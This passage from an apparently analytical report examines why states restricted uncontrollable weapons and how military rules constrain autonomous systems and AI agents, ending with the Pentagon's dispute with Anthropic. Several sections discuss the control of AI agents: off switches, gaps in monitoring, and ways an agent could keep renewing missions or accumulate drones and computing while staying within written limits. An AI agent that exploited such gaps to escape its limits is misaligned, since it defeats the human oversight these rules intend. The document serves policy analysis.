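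No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so locks on warheads don't interfere with daily operations, even when the warheads are on missiles ready to launch. Commanders would use AI agents every day, and making the agents wait for approval would delay every mission. A single mistake by an agent would also usually do far less harm than one with a nuclear weapon, which weakens the case for requiring that agents never act without authorization.

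Permissive action links and launch codes limit who can start an attack. They are direct evidence about delegated authority, because states kept a human in the decision even though it somewhat reduced readiness. They are much weaker evidence about whether states would limit an AI agent's goals. Planners choose a missile's target before launch, and its mission ends when it gets there, so no government has ever had to decide whether to give a warhead an open-ended objective.

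## Weapons that states gave up because they could not control them

The United States dealt with the danger of its nuclear weapons by locking them. Governments have sometimes gone further and given up a weapon because they could not be sure where it would go or whom it would kill. If they do this even when rivals keep the weapon, they might also refuse AI agents whose behavior they cannot predict. But a weapon is easy to give up if it was worth little or if something else can do the same job, so some cases are stronger evidence than others.

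### Germs and nerve gas

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, regardless of what the Soviet Union did. He said these weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

*Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that none of the germs in the American arsenal spread from person to person, so the fear of epidemics does not fit that arsenal well. Commanders had the more ordinary problem that wind could carry the cloud of germs away from the target or back over their own troops. Its victims would also fall ill only days later, too late to stop an enemy attack.

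Even so, secret field trials had shown that germs could kill on a huge scale. Nixon could do without them because he had nuclear weapons. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, "we'll nuke 'em". Germs are also cheap, so a superpower had little to gain from making germ weapons acceptable. Issues in Science and Technology considers it plausible that American planners feared hostile poor countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb".

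Nixon's treatment of nerve gas is another reason to doubt that loss of control decided the matter. In 1968 an open-air Army test of nerve gas in Utah accidentally killed about 3,000 sheep north of the test site. Despite this loss of control on American soil, Nixon kept the chemical arsenal and renounced only the first use of lethal gas. The Soviet Union had a large chemical arsenal, and American generals wanted to be able to retaliate with chemical weapons.

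In 1972 the two superpowers signed a treaty banning biological weapons, with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program through a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. Its scientists worked on smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

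American officials suspected the cause within a year, but the United States did not restart its own program. This fits the two-state game, since germ weapons would have added almost nothing to the country's existing arsenal.

### Drifting mines

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship bumps into them. The mines sank battleships on both sides. Many drifted away and kept sinking ships after the war. At the Hague peace conference of 1907, the Chinese delegation reported that mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians at sea.

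Britain, which had the world's largest merchant fleet, wanted to ban unanchored mines. Other navies found them too useful to ban, since a ship fleeing a stronger enemy could drop them in its pursuer's path. The delegates settled on a text, reprinted by the U.S. State Department, that allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose.

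Limiting how long a drifting mine stays dangerous also limits the area it can threaten. In a current of two knots, a mine drifts two nautical miles in an hour but more than 1,400 in a month. The delegates' rule therefore removed most of the danger to other ships but very little of the mines' military value, because a fleeing ship's pursuer will reach them within minutes.

The rule was legally weak because it applied only in wars where every warring country had joined the treaty. Russia, whose war had prompted the rule, is not among the signatories listed in the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907). *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal history of the treaty, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war. The treaty also doesn't cover modern influence mines, which react to a ship's magnetism, sound or pressure. But the same history concludes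 that the treaty influenced customary law, the rules that states come to accept as binding through long practice.

### A missile that captains did not want to fire

The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which entered service in 1982, could fly several hundred miles and use its own radar to find a ship. Its range was much longer than that of the firing ship's radar, so the crew had to rely on a report from an aircraft or another distant sensor, and the target had moved by the time the missile arrived.

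Suppose an enemy ship is 250 nautical miles away and can sail at 30 knots. A missile flying at 500 miles per hour takes about 35 minutes to get there. By then the ship could be anywhere within 17 nautical miles of its reported position, an area of about 940 square nautical miles. If the report was an hour old when the missile was launched, the area grows to about 7,000.

To deal with this, the missile flew a search pattern. Naval Gazing (2020), a blog on naval history, estimates that the search cut its effective range from about 450 nautical miles to 250. Searching also made the missile more likely to come across the wrong ship, and it could not reliably tell a warship from a merchant vessel. Bryan McGrath, a retired officer who had trained on the missile, called it "a weapon we just didn't want to fire" in an interview for Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). McGrath thought the risk to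 merchant ships might have been acceptable in an all-out war with the Soviet navy, but that in any lesser conflict a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire. He also did not want to waste an expensive missile on an empty patch of sea.

The Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk in 1994. The U.S. Naval Institute gives an explanation similar to the officer's recollection, which would be weak evidence alone. At the time, the fleet could not identify and target ships several hundred miles away. The land-attack Tomahawk, which flies to a point chosen in advance, became a favorite weapon of American presidents.

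The timing matters too, because the Navy gave up the missile after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when it no longer faced the one enemy against whom captains might have fired it. Russia kept its own long-range anti-ship missiles, and the Navy relied on the Harpoon, which had a range of only 67 nautical miles.

When the Navy wanted more range again, it helped develop a new missile, LRASM, with a data link and sensors that can pick out a specific ship in a group. *Army of None* puts its range at up to 500 nautical miles. McGrath told Scharre that the feature he most wanted in a future missile was a data link, so that a crew could send the missile new information in flight.

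### The munition the Air Force tested and never bought

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before aircraft could find them. The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a small flying munition meant to hunt such launchers. According to *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021), it could fly up to 70 miles, search a 62-square-mile area, and destroy anything that matched its library of approved targets.

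Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, writes that the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, an autonomous munition, because its leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the munition searched a larger area or for a longer time. A data link would have let an operator stop an attack, but a link costs money and the enemy can jam it.

LOCAAS had strong support for a while. Aviation Week's *LOCAAS named top priority, plans data link demo* reported that LOCAAS had become the Air Force's top priority in armament development, but that its future might depend on putting a human in the loop. Lockheed Martin, its manufacturer, then tested it with an operator in the loop. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes one such flight of more than 40 nautical miles in 15 minutes, and five successful flights altogether, one with a live warhead. In one test, according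 to Aerospace News, the operator redirected the munition in flight toward a moving target.

So the Air Force had seen the obvious remedy work and still did not buy the weapon. Cost and competition from other weapons probably played a part. By then the Air Force had armed Predator drones, whose crews could watch an area for hours, choose a target themselves, and bring the missiles back if they found nothing. Work also has a reason to stress the risk of mistakes, because he cites LOCAAS as proof that the US military can be trusted to scrap weapons it considers too dangerous. Other countries did not follow the American example. Israel built the Harpy, a munition that finds and attacks radars without human approval, and sold it to several countries, including China.

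The Pentagon had been willing to let a different weapon attack by itself. In 1979 it fielded CAPTOR, a mine anchored in deep water that listened for enemy submarines and released a homing torpedo when it heard one, without anyone approving the shot. Work considers the risk of a mistake extremely low, because no civilians travel underwater, the mine ignored surface ships, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were. A weapon with the same authority was much harder to accept on a road in Iraq, where there were buses.

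### Submarines and merchant ships

In a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before moving its passengers and crew to a safe place, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Lifeboats counted as safe only in calm weather and close to land or another vessel. Germany and Japan both accepted the rule.

A submarine that obeyed the rule had to surface, where a merchant ship with a single gun might sink it, and then wait while the ship radioed for help. The submarine had no room for the merchant ship's crew. The rule took away the surprise that made submarines worth having, and Germany had no other fleet that could cut off Britain's supplies.

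Germany began the Second World War with orders that largely followed the rule, loosened them within months, and declared a total blockade of Britain in August 1940. The United States had entered the First World War largely because of German submarine attacks. But within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, and its submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping Japan lost. The judges at Nuremberg later found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol but did not base his sentence on that violation, partly because the US Navy had done the same.

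The submarines were under control, since their captains generally did what their governments ordered. The governments dropped a limit on the captains' authority that protected other people, but kept limits that served their own policy. For much of 1941, Hitler ordered his captains to avoid incidents with American ships because he wanted to keep the United States out of the war. In April 1945, an American submarine sank the *Awa Maru*, a Japanese relief ship to which the United States had promised safe passage, and killed about 2,000 people. The Navy court-martialed the submarine's captain.

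### The return of the landmine

An ordinary landmine never switches itself off, so it can kill a farmer thirty years after the war ends. *Army of None* cites an estimate from the mid-1990s of more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 122 countries signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997 that bans mines designed to kill people. The treaty still allows anti-tank mines, and Russia, China and the United States never joined it.

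Finland joined the landmine ban in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. In April 2025 its prime minister announced that it would leave (Helsinki Times, *Finland plans to exit landmine ban and raise defence budget*, 2025). Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which also border Russia, left as well, and the last withdrawal took effect on February 20, 2026. Finland now plans to buy a million new mines for €100 million (Zaghloul, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, 2026).

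*Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a study by Sweden's defense research agency, FOI, examines the reversal on mines. Among the reasons it lists are political changes in Finland and the United States and pressures on Finland's population and economy. It gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, drawn from the war in Ukraine. Buried mines were no easier to control in 2025 than in 1997, but these governments now thought they needed them.

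Mines also still endanger civilians. Global Rift reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Overton (2026) warns in *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines* that the purchase threatens decades of humanitarian progress.

The states that negotiated the Ottawa treaty foresaw that they would want mines most during a war. A state can leave on six months' notice, but if it is fighting when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty instead, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

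The five states that left still belong to an older agreement, revised in 1996. Under it, at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must disable the rest, so that no more than one in every thousand mines scattered still works after 120 days. If an army scattered a million, up to 100,000 could remain active after a month and 1,000 after four months. Armies that lay longer-lasting mines by hand must mark, fence and monitor the minefield.

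### Why abandoned weapons can mislead

| Weapon | What users could not control | Military value | Substitute | Did rivals stop? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US biological weapons | Where the cloud went | Mass killing, but slow and dependent on weather | Nuclear weapons | No | Given up |
| Drifting sea mines | Where they went, and for how long | High for a ship in flight | Anchored mines, for some uses | Many signed the rule, Russia did not | One-hour limit |
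| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Which ship it hit | High against the Soviet fleet, low after 1991 | Harpoon, at shorter range | No | Retired, then a successor with a data link |
| LOCAAS | Which vehicle it hit | High against mobile launchers | Drones with human crews | No | Never fielded |
| Submarines against merchant ships | Little | Very high | None for Germany | No | Rule abandoned |
| Landmines near Russia | Who stepped on them, and when | Seemed low in 2012, high by 2025 | Other weapons, in part | Russia never joined the ban | Banned, then brought back |

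Governments can call a weapon uncontrollable after deciding on other grounds that they don't need it. Officials have a reason to do this, because it sounds better to be cautious than to admit that a program failed. Suppose a country has forty weapons that are equally hard to control, but only twenty are valuable. It keeps those twenty and drops the rest, and officials attribute fifteen of the cancellations to the danger of losing control. A historian who studies only the abandoned weapons will find that explanation in three quarters of the cases and might think the danger was a powerful motive, even though it made no difference to any of the forty decisions.

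There is also a bias in the other direction, because officials may reject some weapons as too dangerous before anyone builds a prototype. Those decisions, like the Soviet refusal of a fully automatic nuclear trigger, leave few records.

A fairer test is what states did with weapons that were both valuable and dangerous to release. They kept nuclear weapons and added locks. Finland and its neighbors gave up landmines when they thought they could manage without them, and returned to them when they changed their minds. LOCAAS is the closest case to a state dropping a promising weapon for fear of what it would hit, but the Air Force had drones to use instead.

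### When states stopped and when they added a limit

Fear of losing control was enough to make a state give up a weapon when another weapon could do most of the same job. The state lost little by stopping, so it could do so without waiting for its rivals. When there was no good substitute, states looked for a limit that preserved most of the weapon's value, such as the one-hour rule for drifting mines. They abandoned limits that removed that value, such as the rule on submarine attacks against merchant ships.

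The obvious substitute for an AI agent with an open-ended objective is the same agent on a bounded mission, provided it does nearly as well. An expiry time should be easy to accept when the agent can finish its useful work before then. A rule requiring human approval of every action would be much harder to keep where the enemy is jamming the radio.

One reason for restraint with the Tomahawk doesn't apply to software. Captains hesitated partly because a missile that found no target was lost, but an agent that searches a network and finds nothing can search again. The Finnish case also suggests that a state may refuse a weapon only until it decides it needs it. That reversal could happen faster with agents, because a government can give an agent a new goal overnight, while Finland has to order its new mines from a factory.

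## What military rules require of autonomous systems

Standing rules can keep a single officer from changing an agent's goal overnight. The United States, Britain, China and NATO have all published rules or principles for autonomous weapons or military AI, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade working on a text for all states. Most of these documents call for machines that behave predictably and that people can stop, and several call for limits on what the machines target and on where and how long they operate. None directly forbids commanders from giving a machine an open-ended objective.

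### The Pentagon's directive

US Directive 3000.09, among the most detailed national rules on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials decide what is appropriate for each weapon. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each strike.

The 2023 version of the directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before going on. The fictional robot vehicle that Hepworth and colleagues describe took a detour beyond its limit when its radio failed, but a weapon that followed the directive would have had to stop.

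But this limit applies to each engagement, and a mission can consist of many engagements. An agent given the open-ended goal of maintaining air superiority over a sector could finish each interception within ten minutes and inside the sector, and keep doing so for months.

The directive also requires realistic testing. Developers must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts to it, and must retest it after changes. Operators need clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A radar-hunting munition can meet these requirements much more easily than an agent that sets its own sub-goals, so the rules indirectly favor narrow goals.

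A panel of two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt, including supervised systems such as Phalanx that protect a crewed ship from sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the panel's review, though not the legal review, when the military need is urgent. The limits on time and area still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to check that the design respects them. People who expect rivalry between states to weaken limits would predict frequent use of the waiver in a war.

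The directive applies only to weapons and excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and advisory software. It therefore does not cover a planning system asked to find any route to victory, or an agent that breaks into enemy networks. Commanders would most naturally give goals without an end point to these kinds of agents.

These requirements may already have changed, because the presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days.

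### Off switches and well-defined uses

In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which cover unarmed systems as well as weapons. One is that AI should be "governable", which means the department must design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they show unintended behavior. The advisory board's draft of this principle referred to "unintended escalatory or other behavior", but the department left out the mention of escalation.

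The word "unintended" makes this principle a weak limit on goals. Suppose an officer tells an agent to seek every advantage over an enemy fleet, and the agent starts jamming the radios of passing merchant ships to hide its drones. If she did not foresee the jamming, it is unintended, and she should be able to switch the agent off. But if the agent keeps looking for advantages week after week, that behavior is not unintended, because she asked for it.

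Another of the five principles, that AI should be "reliable", comes closer to limiting the goal. It calls for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Photographing mobile missile launchers would qualify, but maximizing a country's advantage hardly would. A well-defined use may still leave the goal open, though. A program office could define an agent's use as drafting campaign options for a theater commander, test the agent on that, and let the commander ask it for anything.

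NATO's 2021 principles contain nearly the same language on well-defined uses and deactivation. So does the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), an American initiative that is not legally binding. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but Russia and China have not. The declaration adds that when a system keeps learning in use, states should check that its critical safety features have not degraded. The wording in all three texts is largely American, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independently written texts would be.

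Britain's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), focuses more on who is responsible for a system. It directs the main branches of the Ministry of Defence to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The 2022 policy behind it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A human can meet that requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating parameters beforehand, so a limit on area or time can count as a form of human control.

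### China's five criteria

In a 2022 paper for the talks in Geneva, China described the autonomous weapons it considers unacceptable. Such a weapon is lethal, works without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, and kills regardless of conditions and targets. It also "evolves", learning from its surroundings and expanding its abilities beyond what humans expected.

The paper describes an unacceptable weapon as having all five of these characteristics, so a weapon with four of them and a working off switch would seem not to qualify. Few generals would want a weapon with all five, so China gives up very little by condemning it. China considers highly autonomous weapons acceptable as long as humans can suspend them at any time.

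The list is still evidence of what Chinese officials find easy to condemn. Two of the five faults, that nobody can stop the machine and that it develops beyond what people expected, are close to what AI safety researchers fear from open-ended goals. The preference for human control also fits the *PLA Daily* articles that Lim counted, in which a human commander must make the final decision. But the paper covers a weapon's characteristics and doesn't limit the orders a commander may give to a machine he can switch off.

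### The draft in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members first agreed to these talks in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) concluded that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target such weapons can engage and the duration, area and scale of their operation. The group works by consensus, so none of Russia, China or the United States blocked this conclusion.

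The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, turned the conclusion into a longer list. It would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. States should also:

- limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake by itself
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning in real time
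- ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys or disables itself
- keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

These limits would contain much of the harm an open-ended goal could do. Suppose a commander orders an agent to maintain air superiority but allows it to attack only military aircraft, in one sector, for six hours, with at most 12 engagements. The goal has no end point, but the agent cannot attack a thirteenth aircraft or a power station.

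The protection depends on who can renew the mission. If a planning agent issues a new six-hour mission each time the last one expires, the weapon can carry out 48 engagements a day and 1,440 in thirty days without breaking any of its limits. The draft forbids the weapon from changing its own mission, but this rule covers the planning agent only if the agent counts as part of the weapon.

The group changed that definition in the report it adopted on September 4, 2026. Earlier drafts required a weapon's components to be "functionally integrated". The new definition covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that the new wording is much looser. In a network where different sensors and programs pass targets to each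 other, the combination that makes up the weapon may change from one attack to the next. The group's chair said the meaning was the same. If the looser interpretation is right, a planning agent that feeds targets to drones could count as part of an autonomous weapon, and states might have to review its legality as they do for weapons.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty to go further. It and the UN have called for bans on two kinds of autonomous weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes them as weapons that target people and weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force, because of either their design or what happens during use. An agent that invents its own sub-goals could easily fall under the ban on unpredictable weapons. But a predictable agent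 can still have a broad goal, such as attacking every vehicle in a valley until it runs out of ammunition.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorses the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiations. It welcomes the paragraphs on predictability and human control, but objects that the draft no longer limits autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but an autonomous weapon sent after it might strike after they get off, when the bus is no longer a lawful target. The ICRC commands no army, so its position is evidence about humanitarian risks but not much evidence about what generals want.

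The texts compare as follows:

| Text | Limit on the goal | Limits on targets, area or time | Human role | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | None | Engagements must fit the intended time and area | "Appropriate" judgment | Binds the department, with exemptions and a waiver |
| US AI principles (2020) | "Well-defined uses" | None | People can deactivate the system | Department policy |
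| US responsible-AI tenets (2021) | None | None | Oversight and monitoring | Memo |
| NATO principles (2021) | Well-defined uses | None | People can deactivate the system | Political commitment |
| Britain's JSP 936 and 2022 policy | None | Can serve as a form of human control | "Context-appropriate" involvement | Ministry policy |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Well-defined uses | None | Responsible chain of command | Not binding |
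| China's paper (2022) | None, but condemns machines that outgrow expectations | Condemns killing regardless of target | People can suspend the weapon | Negotiating position |
| ICRC proposals (2026) | Indirect, through a ban on unpredictable weapons | Only targets that are military by nature, and never people | Human judgment and control | Proposal |
| UN draft (December 2025) | The weapon may not significantly change its mission | Targets, duration, area and number of engagements | "Context-appropriate" judgment and control | Draft |

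None of these texts limits how much computing power or money an agent may acquire, or how many copies of itself it may run. The drafters were mostly thinking of weapons, which carry a fixed load and can't copy themselves. An agent that kept requesting other units' drones to improve its chances would break few of these rules as long as someone granted the requests.

### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

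The report of September 2026 did not satisfy campaigners for a treaty. Human Rights Watch regretted in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the final text did not fully reflect the group's progress, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. The CCW's members had to decide in November whether to begin negotiating.

At a five-day meeting in Geneva, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had a clear majority early on, but the convention's consensus rule gives every member a veto. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. At around two in the morning, the draft was a plan to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions",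 and by half past three the first had become "elaborate" and the second had been removed. Løvold, who favors a treaty, calls the result a setback, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a significant step forward.

The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should bind them. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

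A state can want limits on its own forces and still refuse to let other countries write or judge them, so the positions of Washington and Moscow don't prove that they want weapons without limits. As in the two-state game, a state may hold back without a treaty, and it may doubt that anyone could check what goals a rival has set. A less reassuring explanation is that the two governments expect to need looser limits one day and want to be free to adopt them, as Finland did with landmines. The votes and drafts in Geneva fit either explanation, but they show that neither government would give up the right to change its position later.

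### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, two days before the Geneva conference ended. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He called the technology "SI", for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.

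Bessent described the understanding inconsistently. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". An automatic gun that shoots down a missile without human approval would break the first rule but probably not the second. He did not define a major action or say what being involved requires, so a general who orders an agent to win the war by any means and makes no further decisions could count as involved.

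In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding resembles earlier promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but it covers all major military operations. It suggests that both leaders see some value in a reputation for keeping humans in charge. It does not limit an agent's goal, because it concerns who takes part in a decision and leaves open what they decide.

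### How far the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

A written rule may have little effect on what engineers build. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined this in an October 2026 report. It surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different weapon or tool that uses AI for work such as identifying targets or processing surveillance.

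The GAO asked the officials about the responsible-AI tenets, six guidelines from a 2021 Pentagon memo on how the department should manage AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most of the officials had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the tenets. But four said that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after fielding. Six had identified risks in using the systems in operations.

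Monitoring is the most worrying gap for AI agents. An off switch helps only if someone notices that the agent has gone wrong, and officials can't count on that if they don't know whether anyone will be watching. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division, which is supposed to teach project teams about the guidelines, had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendations to clarify who oversees AI and address the understaffing, but had done neither by October 22.

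The survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Even if those ten had been chosen at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Some of the projects were also at an early stage, and the director of the GAO's review pointed out that the tenets came in a memo, which has less force than a department instruction. The officials described how the projects were managed, so their answers don't show whether any of the ten systems exceeded a limit or had an open-ended goal. But they do show that the existence of a guideline is poor evidence that a given project follows it.

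Leaders' public statements can also weaken the effect of the rules. In a speech in January 2026, the same month as the Pentagon's new AI strategy, Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. A project manager may expect that acting on the secretary's words will do more for a promotion than following a five-year-old memo that calls for more monitoring. But Hegseth was talking about the pace of development, and a department can rush a system into service even if its task is very narrow.

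## What the Pentagon asks AI suppliers for

Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment also appears, almost word for word, in a document that tells his department how to buy AI. Purchasing orders and contract terms are better evidence than speeches of what a government wants, because they commit money and people. A lawsuit has also made public some of the Pentagon's private negotiations with a supplier.

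### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy on January 9 as a six-page memo from Hegseth to senior leaders and commanders. In it, Hegseth calls military AI a race, concludes that "speed wins", and directs officials to measure how quickly they deploy new systems. Under the strategy, the newest commercial models should reach the troops within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing models.

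The memo ranks the danger of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, and because the paragraph is about adoption rates, the word could also mean agreement among the department's offices. If it has its usual meaning in AI, Hegseth is accepting systems that will sometimes do things their users don't want so that the department can have them sooner. That resembles the judgment in the two-state game that an advantage is worth some risk of losing control. But the advantage he has in mind comes from having AI early, and the memo doesn't address whether agents with open-ended goals fight better than agents with narrow ones.

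Haste can still weaken limits indirectly. A new model replaces the old one, so what officers have learned about how the old one interprets orders may not apply to the new one. Any testing also has to fit within the 30 days. The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must eliminate "blockers", and sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons are department policy rather than law, so the board's power might extend to them, although the memo doesn't mention them.

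Agent Network is one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" that had to show first results to users within six months. Its one-sentence description is about "unleashing" the development of agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". "Unleashing" applies to development and experimentation, not to the agents themselves. The range of tasks is very wide, but each agent's task could be narrow. For example, one might draft a supply plan, another might assign aircraft to approved targets, and a third might check whether a strike succeeded. The description would equally allow a single agent that runs the whole campaign.

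### "Any lawful use"

AI companies usually publish a usage policy, a list of things customers may not do with their models. The memo requires the department to use models without policies that "may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The law firm Holland & Knight warned suppliers in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* that this conflicts with common commercial safety rules and that they might need separate military and civilian products.

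The clause removes limits that the supplier places on the military's use of AI, but not limits that the military sets itself. Similarly, an army that buys trucks would object if the manufacturer forbade it to carry ammunition in them, but it still gives its drivers routes, speed limits and orders to be back by dark.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic refused the clause. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history of the dispute. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance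 of Americans.

That fall, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it.

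Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

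Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's ban and the order to contractors, finding that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not in retaliation for the company's views.

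On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because since 2018 the court has reversed several rulings that favored the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

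Both courts were deciding whether the government could exclude Anthropic in the way it did. Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so even under her ruling it can insist on the clause and buy from another company.

### The fear that a model will stop

The government's main worry was that Claude might fail during an operation. In his memo justifying the designation, Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behavior during combat. This version of the worry was weak, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it. Anthropic also can't see the military's prompts, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two prohibitions.

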